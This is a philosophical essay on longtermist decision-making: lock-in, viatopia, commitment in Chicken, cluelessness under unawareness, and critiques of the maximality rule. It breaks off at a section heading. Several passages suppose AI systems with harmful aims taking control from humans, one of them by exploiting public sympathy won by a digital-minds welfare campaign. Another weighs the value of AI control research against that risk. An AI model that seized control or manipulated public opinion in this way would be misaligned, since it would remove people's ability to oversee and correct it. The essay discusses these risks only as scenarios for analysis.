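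In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill lists several kinds of lock-in that he thinks could happen within our lifetimes, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He isn't very confident that any of them will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence. According to *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

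Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to delay such decisions. For example, countries could agree not to claim resources in space yet, and could write expiry dates into major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

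Other proposals aim to strengthen the people who will make later decisions. Bostrom recommends building capacity for doing good later, and the researcher Brian Tomasik calls a similar strategy "punting to the future". Capacity can mean money, knowledge, wiser institutions, or more people in influential positions who share the planner's values. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen most of what would matter over the next two centuries, but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would help. The example gives the strategy some support, but it covers only two centuries on one planet, and the strategy is supposed to work over millions of years.

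### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then undertake a *long reflection* on what kind of future is best, and only afterwards try to bring it about. MacAskill also promoted the idea.

MacAskill has since replaced it with a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a *viatopia* as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. People lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can see that climbing to higher ground would help. MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative both to designing an ideal society and to Popper's piecemeal reform. He points out that every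 generation has been confident about what a perfect society looks like, and that its descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He also thinks piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it can't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare.

A long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer assumes the reflection must be long, because superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field) might let people do a lot of thinking in a short time. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals and anyone is free to leave, is another candidate.

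MacAskill expects a viatopia to include what he calls *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever its goals. These might include wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. He also thinks viatopian structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This stability is hard to reconcile with keeping options open, since it would make any mistakes harder to correct in institutions that people designed before they knew what to aim for.

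A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose that outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing counts as a viatopia, while a society certain to reach 45 does not. The definition allows a large risk of losing everything, which fits badly with the picture of viatopia as safe high ground.

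The probabilities in this definition are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. The goal is therefore defined by a role, like "whatever it is about filthy places that makes people ill", and can still apply if people's concepts change. But people today must use their own judgement to decide which societies fill that role. If they are missing something that would change the observer's mind, they may build the wrong society and believe that it is a viatopia.

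When MacAskill posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a commenter reasonably asked for cases where aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than piecemeal reform, since reformers also want wealth and safety. The clearest difference is probably timing. A piecemeal reformer might welcome a treaty that solves an urgent problem permanently, while someone aiming for viatopia would want the treaty to expire.

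### Two ways to fail

A proposal to keep options open can go wrong because the options aren't worth keeping, or because the proposed act doesn't keep them open. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni separates these two problems, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. He calls an argument for an act "robust" if it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as important considerations nobody has discovered yet.

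- **Outcome robustness.** Would it be better, all things considered, to move the target in the intended direction?
- **Implementation robustness.** Would the act really move the target that way, without changing other things so much that the side effects outweigh the benefit?

DiGiovanni doubts that trying to stop AI systems from permanently taking control from humans is outcome-robust. People can picture "humans settle space" and "AI settles space" only as very broad categories, and the societies within each could differ enormously. Which outcome is better might also depend on alien civilizations, or on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. He also doubts that the attempt is implementation-robust, because safety research might make AI companies complacent and so increase the danger, or the effort might raise the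 risk of a war between great powers fought with new kinds of weapons.

MacAskill's proposals include a good example of the second problem. One way to slow AI development is to give a single country or coalition a large enough lead that it can pause without being overtaken. As Forethought acknowledges, this also makes it more likely that one extremely powerful body will end up in charge, so an act meant to delay one kind of lock-in could cause another. MacAskill says he expects many of the ideas on his list to prove misguided or even harmful.

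Failures of implementation can matter even when they are unlikely. DiGiovanni gives a schematic case in which an AI might end up in control with benevolent, indifferent or malevolent aims. An act moves 10 percentage points of probability from indifferent to benevolent and 1 point from indifferent to malevolent. If B, I and M are the values of the three futures, the change in expected value is:

0.10 × (B − I) − 0.01 × (I − M)

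The act does harm overall if the malevolent future is worse than the indifferent one by more than ten times as much as the benevolent future is better than it. Someone with only a vague idea of all three futures may be unable to rule this out, even if she is sure of their ranking and of the probabilities.

The researcher Jim Buhler applies the distinction to option value in general. Keeping options open is good on balance only if later people use them well enough to make up for any harm done in preserving them. Whether they will depends on matters that hardly anyone understands, such as whether digital minds can suffer and how people would treat them. Buhler argues that a planner who is unsure whether humanity's survival is good overall can't escape that doubt by trying to prevent other kinds of lock-in, because any act with a large effect on those will also change the chance of extinction.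 The doubt also applies to capacity-building, because someone who can't say whether it is good for her descendants to exist has little reason to think it good to make them powerful.

DiGiovanni has similar doubts about quieter ways of building capacity. If a donor saves money for later, others may do the same and leave an urgent project without funds. If she researches which projects are robust, she may come to favour a worse one. He admits that raising these side effects can look like nitpicking, but answers that people give too much weight to the effects they intend, and that the hoped-for benefits to the far future are just as speculative.

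### What defenders can say in reply

The traditional defence of preventing extinction relies on the same asymmetry as the landowner's case. Survivors who discover that civilization is doing more harm than good can still change course, but nobody can reverse extinction.

An example with invented figures shows when this argument holds. Suppose a surviving civilization is equally likely to head for a future worth +100 or one worth −100. If no one could change course, survival would have an expected value of zero. Now suppose people on the bad path have a probability *q* of noticing and stopping at a value of zero. The expected value of survival is then 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 50*q*, which is positive for any *q* above zero. If the bad future is instead worth −300, the expected value is 150*q* − 100, which is positive only if *q* is above 2/3.

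Here *q* describes only civilizations heading for a bad future. Their rulers may be cruel, or indifferent to the beings who suffer, and so may be the least likely to use the option. The argument gives good grounds for valuing survival if most bad futures come from honest mistakes, but much weaker grounds if they come from bad motives.

Defenders can also combine an attempt to prevent lock-in with efforts to strengthen the people who would have to repair the damage in case it backfires. DiGiovanni, who associates this idea with Michael St. Jules, replies that it doesn't help if the damage is irreversible by the time anyone understands it, or if the people strengthened have different values. He is right about those cases, but he doesn't show that they are the usual ones.

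Another defence draws on *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026), which models unawareness as a lack of time to think. In this model, someone may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply, and can deliberate until the chance of having missed something is small. A planner could then estimate the value of research and reflection. The model fits a job-seeker who forgets about health risks better than a mill owner of the 1830s, who would have needed new measurements and concepts as well as more time to think.

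DiGiovanni himself concedes that people can trust their judgement at scales where they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases, so his argument does not count against the landowner's decision. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), he also says that readers should save resources or take similarly cautious steps if they believe they can justify doing so without arbitrary judgements about what they are missing. He says they should do this rather than pursue more popular projects that do depend on such judgements.

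The case for keeping options open is therefore strongest for decisions like the landowner's, where the act is small, the choice it preserves is clear and the person who chooses later has much the same aims. It weakens as the planner's efforts become larger and her successors more distant. A temporary treaty on space resources probably has fewer ways to backfire than an attempt to control who develops AI first, although both aim to delay lock-in. But that judgement considers only foreseeable side effects, and someone who thinks that unforeseen effects dominate the total will not accept that it shows what is best overall.

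### When it pays to commit early

Extra options can make a menu worse when other people respond to what one is able to do, contrary to Kreps's assumption that they never do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel has fewer options, but she wins because the other driver has to swerve.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, from the research organization Center on Long-Term Risk, is about what happens when someone commits herself in this way and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed her mind. The Center is concerned that advanced AI systems may rush into commitments before they have thought of everything relevant, in order to gain an advantage over one another.

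In its example, a driver called Alice faces another driver who can predict her perfectly. The other driver moves first and does whatever is best for himself, given how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves when he dares, and −10 if they crash. If she decides only after seeing his move, she will swerve whenever he dares, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this and dares, so she gets −1.

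An *updateless* agent chooses a policy from the standpoint she had before the game began, and keeps to it whatever she sees. Alice can adopt the policy of always daring. The other driver predicts this and swerves, and she gets 0.

But Alice hasn't considered that some drivers might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does. She commits to daring, sees the other car keep coming, and only then realizes that its driver might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores this discovery and sticks to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she uses what she understands now to decide what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best with that probability.

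| Probability she should have given to a crazy driver | Always dare | Swerve if he dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Swerve if he dares |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | Swerve if he dares |

Always daring is worth −10 times the probability of a crazy driver, and the other policy is worth −1 whoever she faces, so she should give way if the probability is above 0.1. She doesn't raise this probability after seeing the other driver dare. If she did, she would always swerve, and drivers who could predict this would take advantage of it.

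With a probability of 0.05, Alice keeps daring even though she is certain to crash. A normal driver would have predicted this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy. Her policy does better on average across all the drivers she might have met, but anyone who finds it absurd to drive into a certain collision will see her case as an objection to updatelessness.

Others can also exploit an open-minded agent. If the probability that a driver is crazy is 0.2, Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy drivers. A normal driver who foresees this can dare in order to make her think of crazy drivers, and she gets −1 where her old policy would have given her 0. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a second version of open-mindedness, in which she keeps her old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her. This protects her from normal drivers, but she crashes into every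 crazy one, and by her revised estimate the policy is worth −2 rather than −1. No rule can always give the best policy by the agent's revised estimate and also prevent exploitation. The Center prefers the first version, which seems right, because the −1 already includes the loss from swerving for normal drivers.

A government that has promised never to pay ransoms is in a similar position. Suppose it was thinking of kidnappers who want money when it made the promise, and then meets a group that would take hostages whether or not anyone paid. An open-minded government would ask whether it would have made the same promise had it thought of such groups at the start. If they are rare, it should still refuse to pay, because an exception would give ordinary kidnappers a reason to pretend to be like them. Agreements that expire, as Intelsat's did, are a cruder solution. The parties can rely on them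 for a fixed period, and nobody can escape early by raising a new consideration.

Open-minded updatelessness keeps the advantages of commitment without requiring a planner to ignore everything she learns. However, the planner has to assign the new possibility a probability, and the Center leaves open how she should choose it and whether she should be equally open to revising her values. If Alice can only narrow the probability of a crazy driver to between 0.05 and 0.2, always daring is worth between −0.5 and −2, while giving way is worth −1. The method then doesn't determine which policy she should follow.

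## Suspending judgement about what is best in the long run

Alice has no best policy when the probabilities she can't rule out favour different policies. DiGiovanni thinks people are in the same position whenever they ask which of two acts will do more good overall. He writes for *impartial altruists*, who want to help everyone their acts affect, however distant in space or time. He argues that they have no justified view about which of any two acts has the better total consequences, which philosophers call *cluelessness*, and that they should suspend judgement.

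The worry can arise without unawareness. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. A donor may be confident that the malaria charity does more good in the short run. But both gifts also have effects far into the future, which probably matter more than anything the donor can foresee and are unlikely to cancel out neatly. Unawareness makes the problem worse, because the donor can't list the outcomes she is uncertain about.

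### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni published his argument as a series of essays in 2025. In June 2026 he restated it with three premises about any two acts, A and B:

- **Normative premise.** To justify preferring A for its total consequences, you need grounds to expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence of both acts, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough unless you can explain why it tracks total consequences.
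- **Conceptual premise.** If your picture of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds to expect this idealized self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. The acts are then incomparable, and you shouldn't force a ranking with a precise number or a best guess.
- **Empirical premise.** Because of unawareness, everyone's picture of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

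If all three are true, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any one act to another. People can still have other kinds of reasons, such as honesty, compassion or love for their families.

The empirical premise is the boldest because it covers every pair of acts. When a reader asked whether people are always clueless, DiGiovanni answered that at present they probably are, whichever acts they compare, but that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might change this. One critic who shares many of his doubts thinks that in at least some contrived choices, a person could justifiably believe that one act is impartially better.

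In September 2026, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings. He doesn't require people to know what their idealized self would conclude. For example, someone with exactly as much reason to think this self would value an act at *x* as at −*x*, whatever *x* is, should expect the act's value to be zero. He accepts that there are impartial reasons to give to a good charity, and denies only that the balance of reasons favours doing so. He also doesn't require a formal proof for a preference, and calls it arbitrary only if, on balance, the person has no more justification for it than for the alternatives.

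He also thinks there is positive evidence that people have missed weighty considerations on both sides. He doesn't rely on the mere possibility that someone has overlooked an objection, which would count against every decision. And many of the possibilities people have thought of, such as "AI takes over", are so vague that the argument would have force even if they had missed nothing.

### When the unimagined outcomes decide

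Jim Buhler uses the term *determinative unawareness* for cases in which possibilities the agent isn't aware of determine whether an act is good. He imagines Lola, a longtermist who is considering donating to a campaign for solar geoengineering. Even if she knew every effect of her donation on the climate, she would still have to consider its effects on wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and which technologies become permanent. These effects depend on many possibilities that have never occurred to her.

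In the earlier geoengineering example, with a credence of 0.1 in the catch-all, deployment came out worse if *d*, its advantage in the unimagined cases, was below −90. Lola's unawareness is determinative if the values of *d* she can't rule out lie on both sides of −90, because then she can't tell whether deployment is better, even if she is sure about the known events.

Nobody is in this position when choosing a present for an old friend. DiGiovanni also doesn't worry that a sandwich will have a catastrophic effect on the person eating it, since people understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. Ngo objects that people lack precise models even of simple decisions, yet aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that simple decisions and decisions about the long run differ in degree. Two acts become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices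 about how to make a coarse model precise. This gives him a principled threshold, but people can disagree about which decisions cross it, because they disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

Buhler describes a kind of discovery that might help, though nobody has found anything like it. Suppose people learned that civilizations which would do more harm than good nearly always die out before they industrialize. The fact that ours survived past that stage would then be evidence that it will do more good than harm, whatever else we have failed to imagine.

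### Expected value without a single number

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces ordinary expected value with *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses you can think of about how things might turn out. Each is a coarse description that covers many possible worlds. Add a catch-all for the rest.
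2. Divide each hypothesis into finer versions. These are still only approximations to complete worlds.
3. Give each finer version a value. Then, for each act, collect all the reasonable ways of dividing probability among these versions. Each way is a *weighting*.
4. Work out the act's expected value under every weighting. The result is a set of numbers.

One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every weighting. If their expected values are equal under every weighting, the two acts are equally good. In all other cases, they are incomparable. Decision theorists call this the *maximality* rule.

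In an invented case, a donor has one coarse hypothesis with two finer versions. Act A beats act B by 10 units in the first version and loses by 10 in the second. She can't rule out either of these weightings:

| | Weight on version 1 | Weight on version 2 | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weighting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 − 2 = +6 |
| Second weighting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 − 8 = −6 |

The acts are incomparable. If she could show that version 1 deserves a weight of at least 0.6, A's advantage would range from +2 to +6, and A would be better even without a single number for its advantage. Averaging the two weightings to get zero would treat them as equally plausible, and DiGiovanni sees no more basis for giving each weighting a precise weight than for choosing a precise probability.

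An act can be better than doing nothing and still not be the one to choose. Suppose act P is worth +1 under every weighting, act Q is worth between −6 and +6 depending on the weighting, and doing nothing is worth 0. P is better than doing nothing and Q isn't, but P isn't better than Q, because some weightings rank Q higher. So even if a charity proves that its work does more good than harm, it hasn't shown that donors should prefer it to a riskier charity.

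### Digital minds and AI control

One of DiGiovanni's examples is a campaign for the welfare of *digital minds*, meaning AI systems or other software that may be able to suffer. The campaign could prevent terrible mistreatment and help humans and AI systems cooperate. But it could also win public sympathy for AI systems with harmful aims and make it easier for them to take control.

An advocate might try to compare these effects by dividing the future into narrower cases, according to how hard it is to detect sentience, how sympathetic the public is, and how cooperative AI systems are by default. Ten yes-or-no questions of this kind would give her 1,024 cases. In each, she would still have to weigh the mistreatment the campaign prevents against the control it weakens. AI systems with harmful aims might also refuse to cooperate however well people treated them. DiGiovanni thinks the advocate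 will find reasonable weightings that favour the campaign and others that favour doing nothing.

A reader of the series found the story about takeover very implausible. It requires an AI with harmful aims, a situation in which public sympathy is useful to that AI, and a campaign that affects the outcome, which is a good reason to give it little weight. But the campaign's benefits also depend on several uncertain steps, since the AI systems must be able to suffer, the campaign must change how people treat them, and the change must last. An advocate who discounts the takeover story for having many steps should discount the benefits in the same way.

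DiGiovanni gives figures for his main example, research on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they have harmful aims. He divides the future into four kinds and multiplies the change in each one's probability by its value. He describes the ranges as wild guesses. These are two of the combinations he considers reasonable:

| Future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
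|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In the second estimate, a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than a third as much as one run by an AI that took control from them. Many people would reject that combination, and if they can justify doing so, this pair of estimates no longer shows that the research might be harmful. Another of his comparisons avoids this problem, with the benevolent human future worth 0.6 and the rogue AI future worth nothing. The total still falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 if the research raises the chance of the rogue AI future by half a percentage point, by making the "anything else" futures less likely, rather than lowering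 it by the same amount. To avoid incomparability, a supporter would have to show that this kind of backfire is too unlikely to include.

### Why a small advantage doesn't settle it

Suppose acts A and B are incomparable, with A's advantage over B ranging from −6 to +6. If a sponsor promises to add 1 unit to A whatever happens, the range becomes −5 to +7, and the acts are still incomparable. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. If A and B had been equally good, the extra unit would have made A better, but here the bonus would have to exceed 6 units.

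This explains how DiGiovanni can think that no act is better than any other without believing that all their consequences balance exactly, which would be an incredible coincidence. It also means that a little evidence in favour of an act may not be enough to judge it better. Buhler grants that people today know more about long-run effects than an altruist did in 1800, but he compares them to a swimmer bound for Greenland who starts from the southern tip of Argentina rather than from Antarctica.

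### One has to choose anyway

Donors who refuse to rank their options still have to do something with their money, even if that means leaving it in the bank. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that people who can't produce precise credences must still turn their uncertainty into a decision.

DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives a donor no reason to think that A's consequences are better than B's. The donor can decide on other grounds, perhaps because she promised to support A or because B's work involves deceiving people. An observer might later describe her as if she had ranked every option, but that description wasn't one of her reasons for choosing. This answer seems right, although a donor with no other grounds may have no better way to choose than tossing a coin.

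A more pragmatic response is to ignore the argument, because if it is correct, no act is better than another and nothing is lost by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that if impartial reasons give no guidance, other reasons should decide, so someone who neglects a sick parent to work for a distant cause may be acting against the only reasons that apply. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), an essay on the pragmatic response, accepts that this reply is convincing.

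### Money pumps

Someone who refuses to rank some options may seem open to exploitation. Let A⁺ be act A with the sponsor's bonus of 1. Suppose a trader offers a donor B in exchange for A⁺. Neither is better, so she may accept. The trader then offers her A for B, and she may accept for the same reason. She now has A, which is worse than A⁺ under every weighting. Economists call this kind of sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge her to get back to A⁺ and then repeat it.

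The donor can avoid this by remembering that she gave up A⁺ and refusing to swap B for A. This doesn't go against her preferences, because A isn't better than B. The money-pump argument has to rule this out, so it relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, not on how the agent reached them. DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise.

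His reply protects her from the trader, but it makes the choices open to her depend on what she held before. Two donors with the same beliefs and values might both hold B and be offered A, and only the one who had never held A⁺ could accept. People sometimes let the past guide them in this way, as when they keep to a plan, but it is an odd requirement for someone who cares only about consequences.

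### Deferring to a better-informed self

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about incomparable options that poses a problem for the maximality rule. In a version with the figures already used, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. They put A in the left box and B in the right if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. They then add a bonus of 1 to the left box.

| | Left box | Right box | Left box's advantage |
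|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A + 1 | B | −5 to +7 |
| Tails | B + 1 | A | −5 to +7 |
| Before seeing the coin | half A, half B, + 1 | half A, half B | +1 |

Before she sees the coin, the donor should choose the left box, which is better by 1 under every weighting. But she knows that once she sees the coin, she will regard the boxes as incomparable, however it landed. It seems reasonable to defer to what one would think with more information, and her preference for the left box violates that principle. A person who could rank A and B precisely would never face this conflict.

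DiGiovanni responds that principles of deference don't supply information about consequences. They may show that a tidy set of preferences would rank A and B, but not which has the higher expected value, or why anyone should think so. This is a fair answer for a donor who has to decide between A and B, but it leaves the puzzle unsolved, because the maximality rule still recommends a preference that she is certain to lose as soon as she learns more.

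### Trusting a best guess

Lewis defends precise estimates on practical grounds. People with good forecasting records beat chance on hard questions about world politics, even when they answer quickly. He argues that a similar way of thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which acts are best, and that people who act on precise guesses will make better decisions than people who refuse to form them.

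DiGiovanni thinks the claim about better decisions begs the question, since measuring a method's average performance requires a precise probability distribution over the problems it will face. He also distinguishes forecasting an event from comparing two acts by their total effects. The comparison requires estimating many quantities, and small errors multiply. If a donor knows each of five factors only to within a factor of 2, their product could be 32 times too high or too low. She then has to subtract one such product from another, and the sign of the result may depend on the errors.

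*Should you go with your best guess* argues that indeterminate beliefs can be rational and offer an alternative to acting on a best guess. On this view, intuition can count as evidence, but not as a tiebreaker. A person's feeling that one option is better may partly track the truth and partly track what she finds interesting or what her friends believe. If she can't tell how much it tracks each of these, she can't weigh the feeling any better than the considerations it was meant to help her weigh.

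*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the argument with radical scepticism. People reasonably believe in the external world even though nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that it exists. Similarly, someone might be more confident that preventing a massacre does good than in any premise of a philosophical argument. DiGiovanni accepts this confidence when the judgement draws on all of a person's values. He denies that anyone can simply see which act has the better total consequences, because that depends on a sum nobody has calculated. The comparison with scepticism is weakest on this point, since people constantly experience tables and trees but never the sum of an act's effects on everyone who will ever live.

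### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, invited critiques of the argument. Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026) offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a critique strong enough to move the debate. People submitted 76 essays. The Forum published a selection during EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August, and announced the results on 29 August.

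The judges praised the winning essays but withheld the large prize, because nothing had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. Another, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had written a well-known paper on cluelessness, and the third, Jesse Clifton, had contributed several ideas to the series. Their specific objections to the entries are more informative than their verdict.

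### Thornley's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the winners, argued that even under the maximality rule some acts are better than others. He imagines a claim X about which someone is so clueless that she can't rule out a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. She could also toss a coin between the first two. The table gives the expected number of lives saved:

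| | P(X) = 0.005 | P(X) = 0.5 | P(X) = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the maximality rule, neither bet is better than saving one life for certain, because each does worse under some probability of X. But saving one life is never the best option, and choosing it seems wrong. Thornley takes this as evidence against the normative premise. Someone who keeps the premise still has to address the rule's implication that tossing the coin is better than saving one life for certain, since the coin does better whatever the probability of X.

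A mathematical result generalizes this point. If an act isn't best under any weighting, some random mixture of the available acts beats it under every weighting, as long as the number of acts is finite and the set of weightings is closed and contains every average of its members. To refute DiGiovanni's conclusion, Thornley needs only one real act that is never best. He suggests giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. Giving $5 could be best only if reflection on one's present evidence could make it seem better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, which is hard to believe.

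A commenter pointed out a gap. If a cent makes no difference, gifts of $4.99, $5 and $5.01 are equally good, and $5 may be tied for best. Suppose instead that every cent does the same amount of good or harm. Then $5.01 is better than $5 under weightings on which the charity does good, and $4.99 is better than $5 under weightings on which it does harm. But every other gift between nothing and everything fails the test for the same reason. The test therefore implies that the donor should give the charity all her money or none of it, but doesn't determine which.

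Thornley accepts that extreme acts, such as giving away all one's money, are the easiest to defend. His own rule is to choose an act that is uniquely best under at least one weighting. An agent can find such an act by naming the probabilities she would give if forced to, then maximizing expected value with them. He concludes that being clueless changes little about how agents should choose.

Clifton has three reservations. First, an act that is best under one set of probabilities may be terrible under another. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be uniquely best under some reasonable probabilities and awful under others, which favour leaving to campaign for a pause. Second, he thinks such thin support shouldn't outweigh ordinary moral rules. Third, he doubts that anyone can tell which real acts are never best, because people have so many options that almost any act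 might be in that group.

Clifton's third reservation is about the coin toss. Once the coin lands, the person holds one of the two bets, and by the maximality rule neither is better than saving one life for certain. She therefore preferred the toss while knowing that she would not prefer whichever bet it selected to saving one life for certain, just as the donor with the two boxes knew that she would lose her preference for the left one. Clifton would like to change the rule so that it never requires this, but he doesn't offer a way to do so. The difficulty counts at least as much against the maximality rule as against Thornley, who only showed what the rule implies.

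Thornley has shown that DiGiovanni's conclusion, as stated, is false if the maximality rule is correct and some acts are never best. But his method rules out half-measures and leaves the large alternatives permissible. If one weighting strongly favours a campaign for digital minds and another strongly favours opposing it, the donor may do either.

### Vinding's degrees of justification

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule lets any single weighting block the verdict that one act is better than another. Suppose an act's effect, compared with doing nothing, ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to saving a whole group of people from being tortured for life. Under the rule, the act is incomparable with doing nothing because one end of the range is very slightly negative. If trivial evidence then raised that end just above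 zero, the rule would rank the act as better than doing nothing.

He proposes that one act can be better than another to a degree. If an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, runs from a low of *l* below zero to a high of *h* above it, he suggests this score:

D = (*l* + *h*) / (*h* − *l*)

The score is close to 1 when nearly all the range is positive, 0 when the range is symmetrical around 0, and close to −1 when nearly all of it is negative. A range from −1 to 100 scores 0.98. In the donor's case, A's advantage over B ran from −6 to +6, which scores 0. The sponsor's bonus raises this to 2/12, or about 0.17. A small improvement therefore always raises the score.

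To compare two acts that both have a range of values, he divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by half their combined width. He offers both formulas as simple examples and thinks better ones probably exist. In practice, he recommends doing research to improve people's estimates and building up money and talent that altruists can redirect later.

Clifton objects that the comparison of midpoints can reverse when the same background is added to both acts. Vinding supplied an example himself. Each column is one weighting:

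| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The background adds −1 under the first two weightings and +1 under the others, whichever act the donor chooses. Without the background, A is better to degree 0.5, but adding it makes B better to the same degree. Vinding replies that this might be acceptable, since the background changes the range of total outcomes, and that it happens only where the maximality rule gives no ranking. But an impartial altruist's background includes everything in the universe that neither act affects, and it would be strange if her choice between two charities depended on her uncertainty about a distant galaxy. Clifton prefers to use the midpoint of the *difference*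 between the acts, which no shared background can change. However, that method can rank one act above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

One commenter questioned whether midpoints mean anything, since each weighting is one reasonable way to fill in what the evidence leaves open. Perhaps no weighting is an outlier, and a majority of weightings counts for no more than a minority. Vinding answers that the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable weightings is blurred, which suggests that some are more plausible than others. That seems true, but it supports a formula that uses plausibility, and his two formulas use only the ends of the range.

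DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the attack on maximality, but he doubts that people can estimate the ends of the range well enough for a graded rule to help. Suppose the advocate for digital minds thinks the campaign's value runs from about −100 to about +120, which gives a score of +0.09. A range of −120 to +100 would give −0.09, and she has no good way to choose between the two. A benefit she is sure of doesn't help much either. If an act does 1 unit of certain good and its long-run effects could be anything from −100 to +100, its score is 0.01.

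Vinding's criticism is strong when the range is lopsided, as in the torture case, and the maximality rule does look too strict in such cases. The criticism is much weaker for long-run decisions, because people disagree about whether the ranges for those decisions are lopsided, and in which direction.

### What depends on where the argument fails

Someone who rejects the unawareness argument can't always go back to her earlier plans. DiGiovanni points out that if she trusts best guesses about total consequences, she must guess about all of them. She should look for the act that comes out best after she has considered alien civilizations, acausal trade and any other strange possibilities she knows of. Most arguments for popular projects leave these possibilities out, so her conclusions might be as unfamiliar as DiGiovanni's.

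If she accepts the whole argument, concern for the impartial good gives her no more reason to work on reducing existential risk than to look after the people she loves. She might instead reject only the normative premise and hold that an act is justified if its consequences are good, setting aside those she is clueless about. DiGiovanni thinks she should then arguably prioritize causes whose benefits arrive soon, such as preventing malaria.

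## Acting only on consequences that can be assessed

An impartial altruist who donates to a malaria charity can't easily dismiss her gift's effects in a thousand years, even though they are unclear. Most people would tell her to act on what she knows, which is that the gift will save lives.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that lets a planner set aside, or "bracket", the effects she can't weigh. DiGiovanni is a co-author, so the rule is partly a response to his own argument for suspending judgement.

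### How bracketing works

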